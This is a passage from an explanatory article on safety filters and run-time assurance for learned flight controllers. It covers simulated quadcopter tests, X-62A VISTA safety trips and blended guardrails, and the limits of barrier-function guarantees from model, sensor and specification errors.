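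Both papers tested the idea only on a simulated 1.5-kilogram quadcopter. In the April experiments, the drone had to reach a point and hover. The trained policy, two partly random versions of it and a completely random policy each made 40 runs, and none ended unsafely. The random policy switched controllers an average of 987 times per run, compared with 27 for the trained one, and scored a lower reward, but its worst tilt was almost the same. These results support the claim that safety comes from the list and not from the policy. However, each choice lasted a fixed number of steps, which makes the dangerous kind of switching less likely. Also, 40 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 7 percent.

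The September list had 81 controllers, and the policy chose a new one up to ten times a second. The drone had to move just over a metre and then hold its position. The learned policy's average hover error was 10.9 mm, 18 percent less than the 13.3 mm for a single controller from the middle of the list. These runs started deep inside the safe set, with V at most 0.1 percent of its limit. The team therefore made 700 more runs from states where V was between 5 and 90 percent of the limit, and the drone stayed inside the safe set every time.

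They also trained a policy on a second list, with a wider range of gains. Each controller on it is stable by itself, but the same calculation found no P that works for all of them. The table shows the percentage of runs that stayed safe, followed by the percentage that arrived on time:

| Condition | One fixed controller | Learned choice, certified list | Learned choice, uncertified list |
|---|---|---|---|
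| Normal | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Wind of 2 m/s | 100 / 100 | 100 / 82 | 100 / 100 |
| Changed mass, inertia and motor strength | 100 / 20 | 100 / 22.5 | 100 / 6.5 |
| Sensing delay of 60 ms | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 2 / 81.5 |
| All of these, with less wind and added sensor noise | 100 / 10 | 100 / 12.5 | 0 / 0 |

The proof assumes no delay, so the delay results are weaker evidence for the certificate than they appear. The uncertified list also includes more aggressive controllers, which delay tends to make unstable, so the controllers' gains, rather than the certificate, may explain the difference. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, no policy kept the drone safe.

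The proof also assumes that the model matches the drone exactly, that the motors never reach their limits, and that the planned path has no sudden changes. "Safe" here means only that the drone stays close to that path, so the certified controllers will not avoid a wall if the path goes through one.

Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a shared P excludes some good controllers. This didn't measurably hurt performance in normal conditions, where the policy with the certified list hovered slightly more accurately than the one with the wider list. But hovering is an easy test, and the researchers didn't compare either policy with one that commands the motors directly, as the racing drones do. A list of controllers that all stay close to a gentle path would probably make a drone much slower in a race.

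### Learned controllers in a crewed jet

Hobbs and colleagues use the term run-time assurance for any system that monitors an unverified controller and overrides it when necessary. The controller can be a person. In May 2016, for example, a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system, Auto GCAS, predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

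The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement to test learned controllers on a full-size aircraft. The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 rebuilt to run experimental flight software. In late 2022, it began flying with agents trained by reinforcement learning. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, its safety system dates from the 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft nears a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the jet and hands it to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip things "still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better." He rated every test flight as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying.

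The safety pilots could also disconnect the agent themselves. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the Air Force's own account, reports 21 test flights, including dogfights in which the X-62A came within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16. The pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, which is encouraging. But the account doesn't include the number of automatic disconnections, so it doesn't show how often the agents approached a limit. The Air Force and DARPA, the defence research agency that ran the programme, kept the dogfight results secret. Space War quotes the programme's manager as saying that earlier flights had no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations.

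The safety trips take control away completely. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler system on the same aircraft. Guardrails repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, and measures how close that manoeuvre would come to breaking a limit. It then mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

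λ is 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit, which gives the pilot full control, and rises towards 1 as the margin shrinks. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on acceleration, altitude and position, and the system enforced every limit. This is the best flight evidence for barrier functions on a large aircraft, but the system was supervising a human pilot. The 2024 study *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* put a barrier filter around a network trained by reinforcement learning, but used a simulated X-62A.

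The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes monitors that check whether a learned agent flies as it did in simulation. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the test pilot school also tried stricter rules in April 2026 to keep agents within limits that the operator sets.

Hobbs and colleagues' main argument for this approach is that a filter is easier to verify than the controller it supervises. Commercial aviation expects the most serious failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule used earlier for perfect scores, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure to show this by testing alone, and they would have to start again whenever they retrained the network. A filter has a much simpler job because it only has to keep the aircraft safe. Its proof doesn't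 depend on the network, so it still applies after retraining. But the proof covers only the dangers that engineers described, and it holds only if the machine behaves like their model.

### Where the guarantees stop

**Model error.** Engineers can allow for the weak battery by having the filter always assume the worst-case braking of 7 m/s². The drone is then safe with either battery, but it can't fly as fast. With 1.45 metres of clear space ahead, its top speed falls from 5 m/s to about 4.2. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Ames, 2016) gives conditions under which a disturbance pushes the system only a limited way out of its safe set. Engineers can then place the boundary that much further from the wall, but only if they know the size of the disturbance.

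A filter can also learn how hard the drone can brake, as Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter did for the pendulum. This lets the drone fly faster when the battery is good. But gentle flying may reveal little about braking at full power, and the battery can weaken after the last measurement. The filter then needs a margin for how quickly its estimate goes out of date.

**Sensor error.** A filter calculates h from the drone's estimated position, so if the estimate puts the wall half a metre too far away, the filter acts half a metre too late. A fixed margin covers errors of a known size, but perception failures like those of the racing drones can be much larger. Auto GCAS monitors the systems it depends on and will not start a recovery if one of them has failed, because a false reading could make it fly the jet into the ground. That leaves the pilot without its protection.

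**Unknown obstacles.** A filter that uses a map can't protect a drone from a chair moved after the map was made. If a sensor reliably detects obstacles up to 3 metres ahead, the drone can treat everything beyond that range as a wall. With the original braking and delay, it would then have to stay below about 7.4 m/s. This works for stationary obstacles that the sensor can detect, but the sensor may miss a glass door, and a person walking towards the drone reduces the distance it has to stop in.

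A safety filter can miss harms that nobody specified. The X-62A's agents learned to beat human pilots in early simulations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that these simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, and that the team added such rules before the live flights. A filter that checked only for collisions with the ground and other aircraft would have allowed a turn that damaged the aircraft.

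The filter can also do harm, so Auto GCAS must not start a recovery while the jet is refuelling in the air or landing. Its designers put "do no harm" first and "do not interfere" second, ahead of preventing collisions. They had good reason to worry about interference, since one pilot said a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off.

Engineers can look for missing rules before a flight. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, a hazard analysis from 2022, works through a hypothetical test in which a neural network rejoins a formation while a filter keeps it clear of the other aircraft and inside a boundary. Under the plan, engineers simulate every scenario first and test the filter with a scripted controller as well as the network. A safety pilot stays ready to take over at any time, because a person may recognise a danger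 that the rules don't cover. A small drone has no pilot aboard, and someone watching from the ground may have less than a second to react.
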